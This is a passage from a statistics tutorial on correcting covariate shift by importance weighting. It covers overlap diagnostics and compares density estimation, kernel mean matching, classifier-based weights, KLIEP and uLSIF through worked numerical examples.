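| Normal, mean 0, s.d. 1 | Normal, mean 0, s.d. 2 | 0.5 exp(3x²/8) | Support coverage, but the average squared ratio is infinite |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Uniform from 0 to 2 | Undefined above 1 | None: training misses half the target |

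The average of w(x)² matters because the variance of the weighted loss depends on the squared weights. Recent theory does not always require a bounded ratio. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) also allows ratios with light or heavy tails, provided the analyst caps the largest weights at a suitable level. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimators for unbounded ratios. Neither approach helps where the training density is zero.

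### An input type absent from training

Suppose the training data are still 80% type A and 20% type B, but the target is 20% A, 60% B and 20% of a new type C. The model's loss is 0.1 on A and 0.5 on B, and nobody knows its loss on C.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of target | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.25 | 3 | undefined | |
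| Average loss | 0.1 | 0.5 | between 0 and 1 | |
| Contribution to weighted training risk | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Contribution to target risk | 0.02 | 0.30 | between 0 and 0.20 | between 0.32 and 0.52 |

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the target risk could be from 0.32 to 0.52. The weighted estimate is 0.32, the lowest value in that range, because leaving out type C has the same effect as assuming the model has zero loss on it. More training data from the same source would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the error from leaving out type C.

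The average weight over the training data is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8, which is the share of the target that the training data cover. With full coverage it would be 1, so an average below 1 is a warning sign. Many analysts remove this sign by normalising their weights to average 1, and some estimators, including KLIEP, impose this as a constraint. Here, normalising means dividing the weights by 0.8, which changes them to 0.3125 and 3.75 and the estimated risk to 0.40. That is the correct risk on types A and B together, but it equals the target risk only if the loss on C, the missing fifth of the target, is also 0.40.

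### Overlap with many features

With three types of input, an analyst can find the gap by counting. With many features, comparing the two samples one feature at a time can miss even a complete lack of overlap. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, the inputs are points in a square. Training points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points fill the other two. Horizontal and vertical position each have the same distribution in both samples, yet the samples have no region in common. The true label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. In the training data, the rules "label the upper half 1" and "label the left half 1" both fit perfectly. On the target, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong, but an analyst cannot tell from the observed data which one to choose.

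D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2021) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* how demanding overlap becomes as the number of features grows. They study medical and social research that compares treated and untreated people, but the mathematics also applies to target and training inputs. In the pooled samples, e(x) is the probability that an input x came from the target. Strict overlap means that e(x) always lies between η and 1 − η for some η above zero. If the samples are equally large and η is 0.1, the density ratio lies between 1/9 and 9.

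Under strict overlap, no classifier can separate the two samples with an accuracy above 1 − η. The best possible classifier assigns each input to its more probable source, so it is right with probability e(x) or 1 − e(x), whichever is larger, and neither can exceed 1 − η. But extra features usually make the samples easier to separate. Suppose the features are independent and normal, and each has a target mean 0.1 standard deviations above its training mean. The best classifier then has an accuracy of 52% with one feature, 69% with 100 and 94% with 1,000.

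D'Amour and colleagues also show that, with k features, strict overlap limits the average absolute difference in means to at most √(ΛB/k). Here B depends only on η and the relative sizes of the samples, and Λ is the variance of the data in the direction in which they vary most. For equal samples and η = 0.1, B is about 7.1. If the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, then Λ is 1, so the average difference is at most 0.27 with 100 features and 0.027 with 10,000. The limit may not shrink in this way if the features are strongly correlated. If every feature is a copy of the same one, Λ equals k and the limit stays at about 2.7 for any k. Strict overlap is also easier to satisfy if the two distributions differ in only a few features.

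These results require overlap in both directions, but reweighting requires it in only one, because training inputs that never occur in the target receive a weight of zero. D'Amour and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper (2017) that one-sided overlap is enough to estimate a treatment's effect on the people who received it. That problem has the same structure, because reweighting makes the untreated group resemble the treated group.

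The one-sided limits are slightly looser. If no weight exceeds M, then p(x) is at least q(x)/M everywhere, and even the best classifier has an error rate of at least 1/(2M) on samples of equal size. When M is 9, this caps accuracy at 94% instead of 90%. In the limit on means, M − 1 replaces B, and only the training data's covariance matters. With 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference can be at most 0.28, almost the same as before.

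These calculations show that the checks conflict. Adding features makes a stable p(y|x) more plausible, because fewer influences on the outcome remain hidden, but it makes overlap less likely. Features that identify the source of an example and have no bearing on the outcome, such as a hospital's image format, are safe to remove. But removing age from the earlier disease example would improve overlap and create a conditional shift.

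### A classifier as an overlap diagnostic

The analyst can use the limit on accuracy to check how large the weights must be. The analyst trains a classifier to separate equal numbers of training and target inputs, then measures its accuracy a on held-out inputs. Apart from sampling error, the largest true weight must be at least 1/(2(1 − a)). An accuracy of 90% implies a weight of at least 5, and 99% implies at least 50. The analyst can also look for a region that is much more common among target inputs. If 5% of target inputs but only 0.1% of training inputs fall in some region, the weight must reach at least 50 somewhere in it.

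Low accuracy does not show that overlap is good. The classifier may be too weak to find the difference, or the uncovered region may be small. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of 80% both in the original two-type example, which has full coverage, and in the version with type C, where a fifth of the target has no coverage.

In *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) turn these limits into a formal test. They train a classifier on part of the data and use the rest to calculate an "O-value", an upper confidence bound on the largest η for which strict overlap holds. The bound is valid in finite samples, however poor the classifier is. A small O-value is strong evidence of poor overlap, but a large one doesn't show that overlap is good. Lei and colleagues explain that no test can do better without further assumptions,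 because a region with extreme ratios could always be too rare to appear in the sample. O-values also measure overlap in both directions, so a small one may reflect only training inputs that are absent from the target, which do no harm in reweighting.

In the test from *Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2024), by contrast, rejection is reassuring, because it indicates that any lack of overlap is at most very mild. The test uses only the most extreme estimated values of e(x). If Lei and colleagues are right, this reassurance must depend on assumptions about how the ratio behaves beyond the observed data. The test therefore offers little protection against a separate type of input like C.

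An analyst who finds poor overlap can restrict the target to the inputs that training covers, which is called trimming. In the type C example, this gives a correct risk of 0.40 for types A and B, but the model then needs a rule for recognising type C and passing it to a person. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) notes that standard trimming does not describe the covered region in an interpretable way. Trimming may also discard most of the data. The 2017 paper by D'Amour and colleagues shows that the share of the pooled sample with e(x) between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − a)/η, where a is the accuracy of the best classifier. If a is 99% and η is 0.1, at most 10% of the pooled sample remains.

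### Whether the target sample is representative

The weights make the training data resemble whatever target sample the analyst supplies. Suppose the real target is 20% A and 80% B, but the analyst collects inputs only on weekdays, when the two types are equally common. The weights become 0.625 and 2.5, and the estimated risk is 0.30 instead of 0.42. Checking the average weight or the overlap would not reveal the error, because the weights average exactly 1 and a classifier would find good overlap. The remedy is to define the population and period of use and sample inputs from them at random. Comparing inputs collected at different times or places can reveal some problems, but only among the times and places the analyst included.

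Even a random sample can miss rare inputs. A sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing a type of input that makes up 1% of the target. If the training data lack that type too, none of the overlap diagnostics can detect the gap.

In some applications, no target sample exists when the model has to be trained or chosen. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) criticises existing methods for assuming either a specific kind of shift or access to deployment data, since these assumptions often fail in real medical settings. It cites a study of intensive care records in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across hospitals. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) considers a clinician choosing among published models without detailed data on future patients. Its method uses external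 summary information to weight the training data. This weighting can correct for differences in the summarised features, but the summaries cannot determine the full density ratio, because different distributions can have the same averages.

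## Estimating weights by density estimation, moment matching and classification

Where counting fails, an analyst has to pool information from similar inputs. Kernel density estimation, kernel mean matching and classification are three different ways to do this. They all use n training inputs and m target inputs, and ignore the training outputs.

### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation puts a small bump, called a kernel, on each data point and averages the bumps. The bump is usually a normal density with standard deviation σ, known as the kernel width. For training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a kernel K, the estimated training density is

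p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ).

The analyst estimates the target density q̂(x) from the target inputs in the same way and gives training example i the weight q̂(xᵢ)/p̂(xᵢ).

The main settings are the two kernel widths, which Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) choose separately by likelihood cross-validation. For each candidate width, they fit the density to part of a sample and calculate the average log density of the held-out points, then keep the width with the highest average. This gives a good width for each density, but the two widths may not work well together for estimating the ratio.

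The estimate at x depends mostly on the points within about one kernel width of x, and the number of those points varies by chance. If 4 training inputs are expected near x, the count has a standard deviation of about 2. Finding only 2 would halve the denominator and double the weight, as in the earlier example.

Small counts become more common as the number of features grows. The table assumes a box-shaped neighbourhood and 1,000 inputs spread evenly, with each feature between 0 and 1.

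| Features | Inputs expected in a box of side 0.2 | Side of a box expected to hold 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.63 |

With ten features, a narrow kernel centred on a training input almost never covers any other training inputs. The estimated training density is then about the same at all of them, because each estimate comes only from the input's own kernel. A wide kernel covers more inputs but makes the estimated training and target distributions more alike. For example, suppose training inputs are normal with mean 0 and target inputs are normal with mean 1, both with standard deviation 1. The true weight at x = 2 is about 4.5, but a kernel width of 1 would give a weight of about 2.1 even with unlimited data.

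Sugiyama and colleagues tested the effect of dimension with 100 training inputs and 1,000 target inputs, repeating each experiment 100 times. Only the first feature differed in distribution between the two samples. As the total number of features increased from 1 to 20, the error of kernel density estimation rose sharply, while a classifier had much smaller errors. The design suits direct methods for the reason Tian's example illustrated.

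In their 2010 review, Sugiyama and colleagues call it an open question whether direct methods are provably better than dividing two non-parametric density estimates. Direct estimation nevertheless became the dominant strategy for covariate shift, according to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026).

### Matching kernel averages

The simplest form of moment matching weights one sample so that a single average matches the other sample's. For example, an analyst could weight patients so that their mean age matches the clinic's. But many sets of weights would do this, and some would give the wrong mix of young and old patients. Matching the average squared age as well would help, but no finite list of such averages guarantees the true ratio, even with unlimited data.

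Kernel mean matching (KMM) uses kernel averages instead. A kernel k(x, c) measures how similar x is to a location c. The usual choice is exp(−‖x − c‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 when x = c and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel average at c is the sample's average similarity to c, which roughly measures how much of the sample lies nearby. With c at age 70 and σ = 5 years, a patient aged 70 counts as 1, one aged 75 as 0.61 and one aged 85 as 0.01. If two distributions have the same kernel averages at every location, they are identical.

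Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, introduced the method. They minimise the squared distance between the weighted training averages and the target averages. Writing z₁, …, zₘ for the target inputs, this is a quadratic program: minimise

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ κᵢ wᵢ, where κᵢ = (n/m) Σⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ),

subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ B and |(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ − 1| ≤ ε.

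The first term penalises large weights on training inputs that are close to each other, so inputs in a crowded region share the weight. The second term rewards large weights on training inputs that have many target inputs nearby. The constraints limit each weight to B and keep the average weight within ε of 1.

In the two-type example, suppose the similarity is 1 for inputs of the same type and 0 otherwise, and there are 80 A and 20 B training inputs, and 20 A and 80 B target inputs. κ is 20 for each A and 80 for each B. If all A inputs have weight a and all B inputs have weight b, the program minimises ½(80a)² + ½(20b)² − 1,600a − 1,600b. The solution is a = 0.25 and b = 4, the correct weights. If the upper bound on the weights is 2 and their average is fixed at 1, the solution is a = 0.75 and b = 2, and the estimated target risk falls from 0.42 to 0.26. A tight bound therefore makes the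 weights less variable but biases the estimate.

Huang and colleagues used B = 1,000 and ε = (√n − 1)/√n in their experiments. With 100 training inputs, ε is 0.9, so the average weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9. The total weight is at most 190, so no single weight can reach the bound of 1,000. These settings are too loose to provide much stability. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), who apply KMM to prediction sets in *KMM-CP*, say the constraints control the variance of the weights, but this requires a small enough B.

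KMM can do better than weighting by the true ratio. Huang and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment of fitting a straight line to a cubic curve, and over 100 trials KMM gave a lower error than the true weights, probably because it matches the inputs actually drawn. If a training sample of 100 contains 25 B inputs instead of the expected 20, the true weights give B about 84% of the total weight. KMM lowers each B input's weight to 3.2, which keeps B's share at 80%.

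### Choosing the kernel width

With a very narrow kernel, each training input is similar only to itself, and KMM gives all of them nearly equal weights. With a very wide kernel, all inputs are similar to one another, so almost any weights that average 1 match the target. The width must lie between these extremes, but the usual way of choosing it does not work here.

Cross-validation would compare the held-out mismatch at different kernel widths, but the width also changes how the mismatch is measured. A very wide kernel makes the mismatch close to zero even for bad weights, so the comparison could favour a kernel that cannot detect the shift. *Bayesian Learning of Kernel Embeddings* (2016) also notes that simple cross-validation is not possible for this kind of problem.

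Most users instead set the width to the median distance between pairs of inputs. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call this a safe choice in many circumstances but say there is little theory to explain why. It can fail when, for example, the inputs form ten equally large, tight clusters that are far apart. About 90% of pairs then come from different clusters, so the median reflects the distance between clusters, and the kernel can hardly detect a shift within one. In their 2009 paper, Sugiyama and colleagues attribute KMM's large errors in estimating the ratio to an inappropriate width, but found that the median worked reasonably well for detecting outliers.

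The choice of kernel can greatly affect how much data KMM needs. In *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, Yu and Szepesvári (2012) study the use of KMM to estimate an average over the target, such as a model's average loss. If the expected loss, as a function of the input, belongs to the space of functions that the kernel generates, the error shrinks like 1/√n when both samples grow together, so halving it takes four times as much data. For functions that match the kernel less well, halving the error can take 16 times as much data or more. In the worst cases they consider, the error bound shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the sample size, so halving the bound could require going from 1,000 inputs to a million.

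Large weights also slow convergence. Huang and colleagues show that, even with the true weights, the bound on the mismatch depends on √(B²/n + 1/m), where B is the largest ratio, n is the number of training inputs and m is the number of test inputs. If B is 10, 10,000 training inputs give the same B²/n term as 100 would if B were 1. The number of features does not appear in this bound, but adding features often increases the largest ratio. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (Lam, Li and Prusty, 2020) adds that when the distributions are far apart, most weights shrink towards zero while a few become huge.

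### Why basic KMM gives weights only at the training points

The quadratic program in KMM finds n weights, one for each training input. It gives no formula for the weight of any other input, so an analyst who collects another labelled example has to solve the program again. For the same reason, the analyst can't test the estimated ratio in the usual way, by evaluating it on held-out inputs.

The 2010 review by Sugiyama and colleagues describes a variant that fits a function r(x) = Σ θₗψₗ(x), where the ψₗ are fixed functions and solving the program gives their coefficients θₗ. The fitted function gives a weight for any input and allows cross-validation of the bound B. The kernel width is still difficult to choose, because mismatches computed with different widths are not comparable.

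### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

The third approach turns weight estimation into an ordinary classification problem. The analyst labels the target inputs 1 and the training inputs 0, pools them, and trains a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that an input x in the pool came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

c(x) = m q(x) / (m q(x) + n p(x)), so w(x) = q(x)/p(x) = (n/m) × c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

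In the two-type example with equal samples, the correct probabilities are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B.

The factor n/m corrects for unequal sample sizes. With 10,000 training inputs and 1,000 target inputs, the pool contains 2,000 training inputs and 800 target inputs of type B. The probability that a type B input comes from the target sample is 800/2,800 = 0.286, which gives odds of 0.4. Multiplying by n/m = 10 gives the correct weight of 4. Without the factor, every weight would be ten times too small, and the estimated target risk would be 0.042 instead of 0.42. If the software already makes the two classes count equally, the analyst should leave the factor out.

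Logistic regression is the standard classifier for this purpose. It models the log odds as a weighted sum of features, so the estimated ratio is the exponential of such a sum and is always positive. The ratio exp(x − 1/2) from the earlier table of normal distributions fits this form. If the standard deviations differ, the model also needs x² as a feature. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) states more generally that logistic regression is suitable when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal distributions.

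The classifier's settings are the choice of features and the strength of regularisation, which pulls the weights towards equality. An analyst can choose both by cross-validation, unlike the kernel width in KMM, because the pooled data show which sample each input came from. The classifier also gives a weight for any new input.

A flexible classifier may memorise the pooled data. It would then give every training input a probability, and therefore a weight, near 0. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the data so that each example is weighted with a classifier that was not trained on it. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) uses cross-fitting on data that include Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers.

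### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the inputs it gives a probability of 0.8 come from the target. The weight depends on the exact probability, while accuracy depends only on whether the probability is above or below 0.5. The table shows three classifiers with the same accuracy on the two-type example with samples of equal size.

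| | Underconfident | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for A and B | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Weights for A and B | 0.67, 1.5 | 0.25, 4 | 0.05, 19 |
| Average weight in training | 0.83 | 1 | 3.84 |
| Estimated target risk | 0.20 | 0.42 | 1.90 |
| Log loss | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The overconfident classifier gives an estimated risk of 1.90, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Dividing the weights by their average changes the three estimates to 0.24, 0.42 and 0.50, so normalising reduces the errors but does not remove them. An average weight far from 1 is again a warning sign, but the average can be close to 1 even when individual weights are wrong, because their errors can cancel.

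A small change in the classifier's probability affects the weight most when the probability is close to 1. With samples of equal size, raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the weight from 1 to 1.04, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the weight from 49 to 99. Laghuvarapu and colleagues also warn that classifier-based weights are sensitive to calibration.

In their 2010 review, Sugiyama and colleagues choose among classifiers by held-out misclassification error, which would not distinguish the three classifiers in the table. Log loss, the average negative log-likelihood, is a better criterion because the true probabilities minimize it on average. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* supports this choice by showing that if a classifier's expected log loss is close to the lowest possible, its estimated ratio is the exact ratio of two distributions close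 to the real ones. The paper's guarantee for weighting also requires capping the largest weights.

An analyst can recalibrate a classifier by using held-out data to map its outputs to observed frequencies, but calibration alone does not make the weights correct. With equal numbers of training and test inputs, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives every input a weight of 1. A calibrated classifier assigns each input the average true weight of all training inputs with the same score, so it must also give different scores to inputs with different true weights.

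### Which method suits which data

In their 2009 paper, Sugiyama and colleagues compared the three approaches on nine regression and classification datasets, using 100 training examples and 500 target inputs for each. They created the covariate shifts artificially and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives test error relative to training without weights, so a value above 1 means weighting made predictions worse. Four of the datasets belong to the "kin" family.

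| Method | Average, all nine | Average, four kin datasets | Average, other five | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 2 of 9 |
| KMM with median width | 1.17 | 1.45 | 0.96 | 4 of 9 |
| Logistic regression | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 5 of 9 |

All three methods made predictions worse on every kin dataset, but KMM and logistic regression helped slightly on average on the other datasets. KLIEP and uLSIF, which the same researchers helped develop, had overall averages of 0.94 and 0.96. Huang and colleagues had reported a much better result for KMM, which beat unweighted training in all 23 of their benchmark experiments. Each team got better results for its own methods, and the teams used different datasets and ways of setting the kernel width.

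Kernel density estimation is reasonable with one to three features and thousands of inputs in each sample. The analyst can plot both densities and see where the training density is too low to trust the ratio. If the analyst knows the form of the densities, fitting them directly can be the best choice even with more features. The 2010 review cites a theoretical result that dividing maximum-likelihood density estimates is more accurate than logistic regression when both densities belong to a known exponential family. This advantage depends on choosing the right family.

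Kernel mean matching (KMM) suits a fixed training set of up to a few thousand examples, especially when the analyst wants an explicit limit on the weights. It avoids estimating densities in many dimensions, but it requires storing a similarity for every pair of training inputs. With 50,000 training inputs, that is 2.5 billion numbers, or about 20 gigabytes at double precision.

Classification is the most practical of the three for large samples with many features, because standard software can handle them and models can be compared by held-out log loss. It is less reliable when the two distributions are so far apart that most predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Estimating the ratio from raw inputs such as images can also be difficult. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports more success in estimating it from a vector of a model's scores. However,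 the scores only summarise the inputs, so the earlier warning from Johansson and colleagues about summaries applies.

With only about a hundred training examples, as in the nine-dataset comparison, errors in the weights can outweigh the benefit of correcting the shift, so the analyst should keep the unweighted model as a candidate.

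## Estimating weights by fitting the density ratio directly

KLIEP and least-squares fitting start from a formula for the ratio and adjust it to the two samples. The formula is

r(x) = Σₗ θₗψₗ(x),

where each ψₗ is a fixed function that is never negative, usually a Gaussian kernel centred on one of the inputs. The analyst fits the coefficients θₗ. As with a classifier, and unlike basic KMM, the result gives a weight for any input.

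### KLIEP

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, introduced KLIEP. If r were exactly right, r(x)p(x) would equal the target density q(x). KLIEP makes the two as close as possible in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise:

E_q[log(q(x) / (r(x)p(x)))] = E_q[log w(x)] − E_q[log r(x)].

The first term on the right does not depend on r, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of log r(x) over target inputs. This requires no estimate of either density.

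On its own, this average has no maximum, because multiplying r by a larger constant always raises it. But the true ratio averages 1 over the training distribution whenever overlap holds, so r must do the same. With training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and target inputs z₁, …, zₘ, KLIEP therefore solves this problem: maximise

(1/m) Σⱼ log r(zⱼ), subject to (1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ) = 1 and θₗ ≥ 0 for every l.

The problem is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The algorithm moves the coefficients in the direction that raises the objective, shifts them back towards the constraint, sets any negative ones to zero and rescales them so that r averages 1. It repeats these steps until the coefficients converge, often with many at zero. The algorithm uses the training inputs only to compute each kernel's average over them, which it does once, so a large training set adds little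 computation.

In the two-type example, let one function equal 1 for type A and 0 for type B, and let the other equal 0 for type A and 1 for type B. The coefficients are then the two weights, a and b. KLIEP maximises 0.2 log a + 0.8 log b subject to 0.8a + 0.2b = 1. A small increase in a raises the objective by 0.2/a per unit and the left side of the constraint by 0.8 per unit, a ratio of 0.25/a. The same ratio for b is 4/b. The two ratios are equal at the maximum, so b = 16a, and the constraint then gives a = 0.25 and b = 4. The objective is 0.83 at these weights, compared with 0 for equal weights and 0.79 for a = 0.125 and b = 4.5.

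Fixing the average weight at 1 also hides any lack of overlap. At KLIEP's solution, each kernel's share of the total training weight equals its average share of r(z) over the target inputs. If a fifth of the target inputs form a remote cluster, like type C in the earlier example, the kernels centred there supply almost all of r(z) in the cluster, so they receive about a fifth of the training weight. That weight goes to the nearest training inputs, however far away they are.

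### Least-squares importance fitting

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, instead minimise half the average squared error of the ratio over the training distribution. Expanding the square gives

½E_p[(r(x) − w(x))²] = ½E_p[r(x)²] − E_p[r(x)w(x)] + ½E_p[w(x)²].

The unknown ratio w appears in two of these terms. The last term does not depend on r, so it can be ignored, and the reweighting identity turns the middle average into E_q[r(x)]. What remains is

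J(r) = ½E_p[r(x)²] − E_q[r(x)].

The analyst can estimate the first average from the training inputs and the second from the target inputs. It makes sense to measure the error over the training distribution because the analyst will use the weights on training examples.

Substituting the formula for r makes J a quadratic function of the coefficients:

½ Σₗ Σₖ θₗθₖHₗₖ − Σₗ θₗhₗ,

where Hₗₖ is the average of ψₗ(x)ψₖ(x) over training inputs and hₗ is the average of ψₗ(z) over target inputs. Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) adds a penalty λ Σₗ θₗ, which discourages large coefficients, and requires every θₗ to be at least zero.

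As λ changes, the LSIF solution moves along straight segments, so an algorithm can trace the solutions for all values of λ without solving each problem from scratch. Kanamori and his co-authors found this algorithm unreliable in practice. When the kernels are very narrow or very wide, H is close to singular, so small errors in it cause large errors in the solution, and these build up along the path.

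### uLSIF by hand

Unconstrained LSIF (uLSIF) drops the requirement that the coefficients be non-negative. It also changes the penalty to (λ/2) Σₗ θₗ², because the original penalty would reward negative coefficients. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a system of linear equations,

(H + λI)θ = h,

where I is the identity matrix. The analyst solves the system once and replaces any negative coefficients with zero. Kanamori and colleagues show that the result is close to the LSIF solution when λ and the kernel width are large.

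In the two-type example, no input belongs to both types, so the off-diagonal entries of H are zero. The diagonal entries are the training shares and the entries of h are the target shares, so H = diag(0.8, 0.2) and h = (0.2, 0.8). The system separates into (0.8 + λ)a = 0.2 and (0.2 + λ)b = 0.8.

| Method | Weight for A | Weight for B | Average training weight | Estimated target risk | Estimate after normalising |
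|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| LSIF or uLSIF, λ = 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| LSIF, λ = 0.1 | 0.125 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| uLSIF, λ = 0.1 | 0.22 | 2.67 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Regularisation shrinks the weights towards zero, so their average falls below 1 even though the training data cover the whole target. An analyst who uses the average weight to check coverage should therefore compute it with little or no regularisation. The uLSIF penalty also changes the balance between the types, because it multiplies A's weight by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and B's by 0.2/0.3 = 0.67, shrinking the type that is rarer in training more. Normalising the weights brings their average back to 1, but B still has 75% of the total weight instead of 80%.

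The benefit of this bias is lower variance in small samples. A training sample of 10 contains two B inputs on average, but about 27% of such samples contain only one. If the target shares are known exactly, the unregularised weight for B is 0.8/0.1 = 8 in a sample with one B input and 2.67 in a sample with three. With λ = 0.1, the two weights are closer together, at 4 and 2.

### Kernel centres, width and regularisation

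For real inputs, both methods replace the indicator functions with Gaussian kernels centred on target inputs. The ratio is usually large where target inputs are common and training inputs are rare, and approximating a function takes more kernels where it is large than where it is close to zero. Sugiyama and colleagues also tried centring kernels on both samples in preliminary experiments, but this took slightly more computation and did not improve the results. To save time, uLSIF uses at most 100 centres, picked at random from the target inputs. The linear system then has at most 100 unknowns, however large the samples are.

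A sum of Gaussian kernels falls to zero far from every centre. This is right for training inputs that never occur in the target, but a ratio such as exp(x − 1/2) keeps rising with x, so the fitted weights are too small beyond the outermost centres.

The kernel width controls how quickly the estimated ratio can change. Kanamori and colleagues illustrate this with 200 training inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and 1,000 target inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. With λ fixed at 0.2, a width of 0.1 gave a ratio with too sharp a peak, and a width of 1.0 smoothed the peak away. Cross-validation chose 0.3 for uLSIF, which suits this example well because the true ratio is a Gaussian bump of width 0.29, centred near x = 2.33. The test is an easy one, since few real ratios have exactly the shape of the kernel.

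Cross-validation works here because neither method's score depends on the kernel, whereas in KMM changing the kernel width also changes the measure of mismatch. For least squares, the score is J on held-out inputs. In the two-type example with unlimited data, J is −1.625 for the true weights, −1.447 for the uLSIF weights with λ = 0.1 and −0.5 for equal weights. The gap between a method's score and −1.625 is half the mean squared error of its weights, so we can find the most accurate weights by choosing the lowest score, without observing the true ratio.

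uLSIF can use leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one training input and one target input at a time, at little extra cost. If n is smaller than m, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ [½r₋ᵢ(xᵢ)² − r₋ᵢ(zᵢ)],

where r₋ᵢ is the ratio fitted without xᵢ and zᵢ. Removing one training input changes H in a simple way, so a standard matrix formula can update the existing solution without solving the system again. With 100 training inputs, nine widths and nine values of λ, the direct approach would need 8,100 fits. The formula gives the same scores for roughly the cost of 81.

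KLIEP's cross-validation splits only the target inputs. The analyst fits the ratio to part of them, using all the training inputs in the constraint, and keeps the width with the highest average log ratio on the rest. This suits the common case of few training inputs and many target inputs. However, the score cannot detect a ratio that averages 1 on these training inputs but not on new ones. Sugiyama and colleagues note in the 2008 paper that likelihood cross-validation for density estimation can fail to find the right width even with unlimited data, and they leave open whether KLIEP can fail in the same way.

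### One convex function for each method

The Bregman framework described earlier yields least squares, KLIEP and logistic regression through different choices of one convex function f. At a single input, the divergence between the true ratio w and the fitted ratio r is

f(w) − f(r) − f′(r)(w − r),

where f′ is the slope of f. This is the height of f at w above the straight line that touches f at r. It is zero if r = w and positive otherwise, provided that f is strictly convex.

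To fit r, the analyst averages the divergence over the training distribution. The term f(w) does not depend on r, and the reweighting identity replaces E_p[f′(r)w] with E_q[f′(r)]. As Sugiyama and colleagues show in their 2010 review, this leaves

E_p[f′(r)r − f(r)] − E_q[f′(r)],

which the two samples can estimate for any choice of f. The table shows the loss for three choices, without constants. Its last two columns give the second derivative f″(w), because a small error e in the ratio adds about ½f″(w)e² to the divergence.

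| Method | f(t) | Loss | f″ at w = 0.25 | f″ at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | ½(t − 1)² | ½E_p[r²] − E_q[r] | 1 | 1 |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_p[r] − E_q[log r] | 4 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | E_p[log(1 + r)] + E_q[log(1 + 1/r)] | 3.2 | 0.05 |

KLIEP's constraint fixes E_p[r] at 1, so only the average of log r affects the loss. The loss in the last row is the classifier's log loss when the two samples are weighted equally and r/(1 + r) is the predicted probability that an input came from the target.

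If the model can represent the true ratio, all three losses are lowest at that ratio, so all three give weights of 0.25 and 4 in the two-type example. If it cannot, the three methods approximate the ratio differently. Least squares penalizes an error of 0.1 equally whether the true weight is 0.25 or 4. KLIEP penalizes it 16 times as heavily at 0.25 as at 4, and logistic regression 64 times as heavily.

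Tian's bound on the target risk depends on the average absolute error of the weights, which favours least squares. But least squares lets a few training inputs with very large weights dominate the fit, and these inputs often lie where the training sample has the least data. The framework can also be used to design new estimators. In their paper on the Bregman divergence, Sugiyama and colleagues derive a more robust one from the power divergence, another member of the family.

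Their 2010 review adds a rule for choosing between the established methods. If the logistic model is correct, logistic regression has the lowest variance in large samples among a broad class of estimators. If the model is wrong, as they expect in practice, they recommend fitting the ratio directly.

### Convergence and numerical stability

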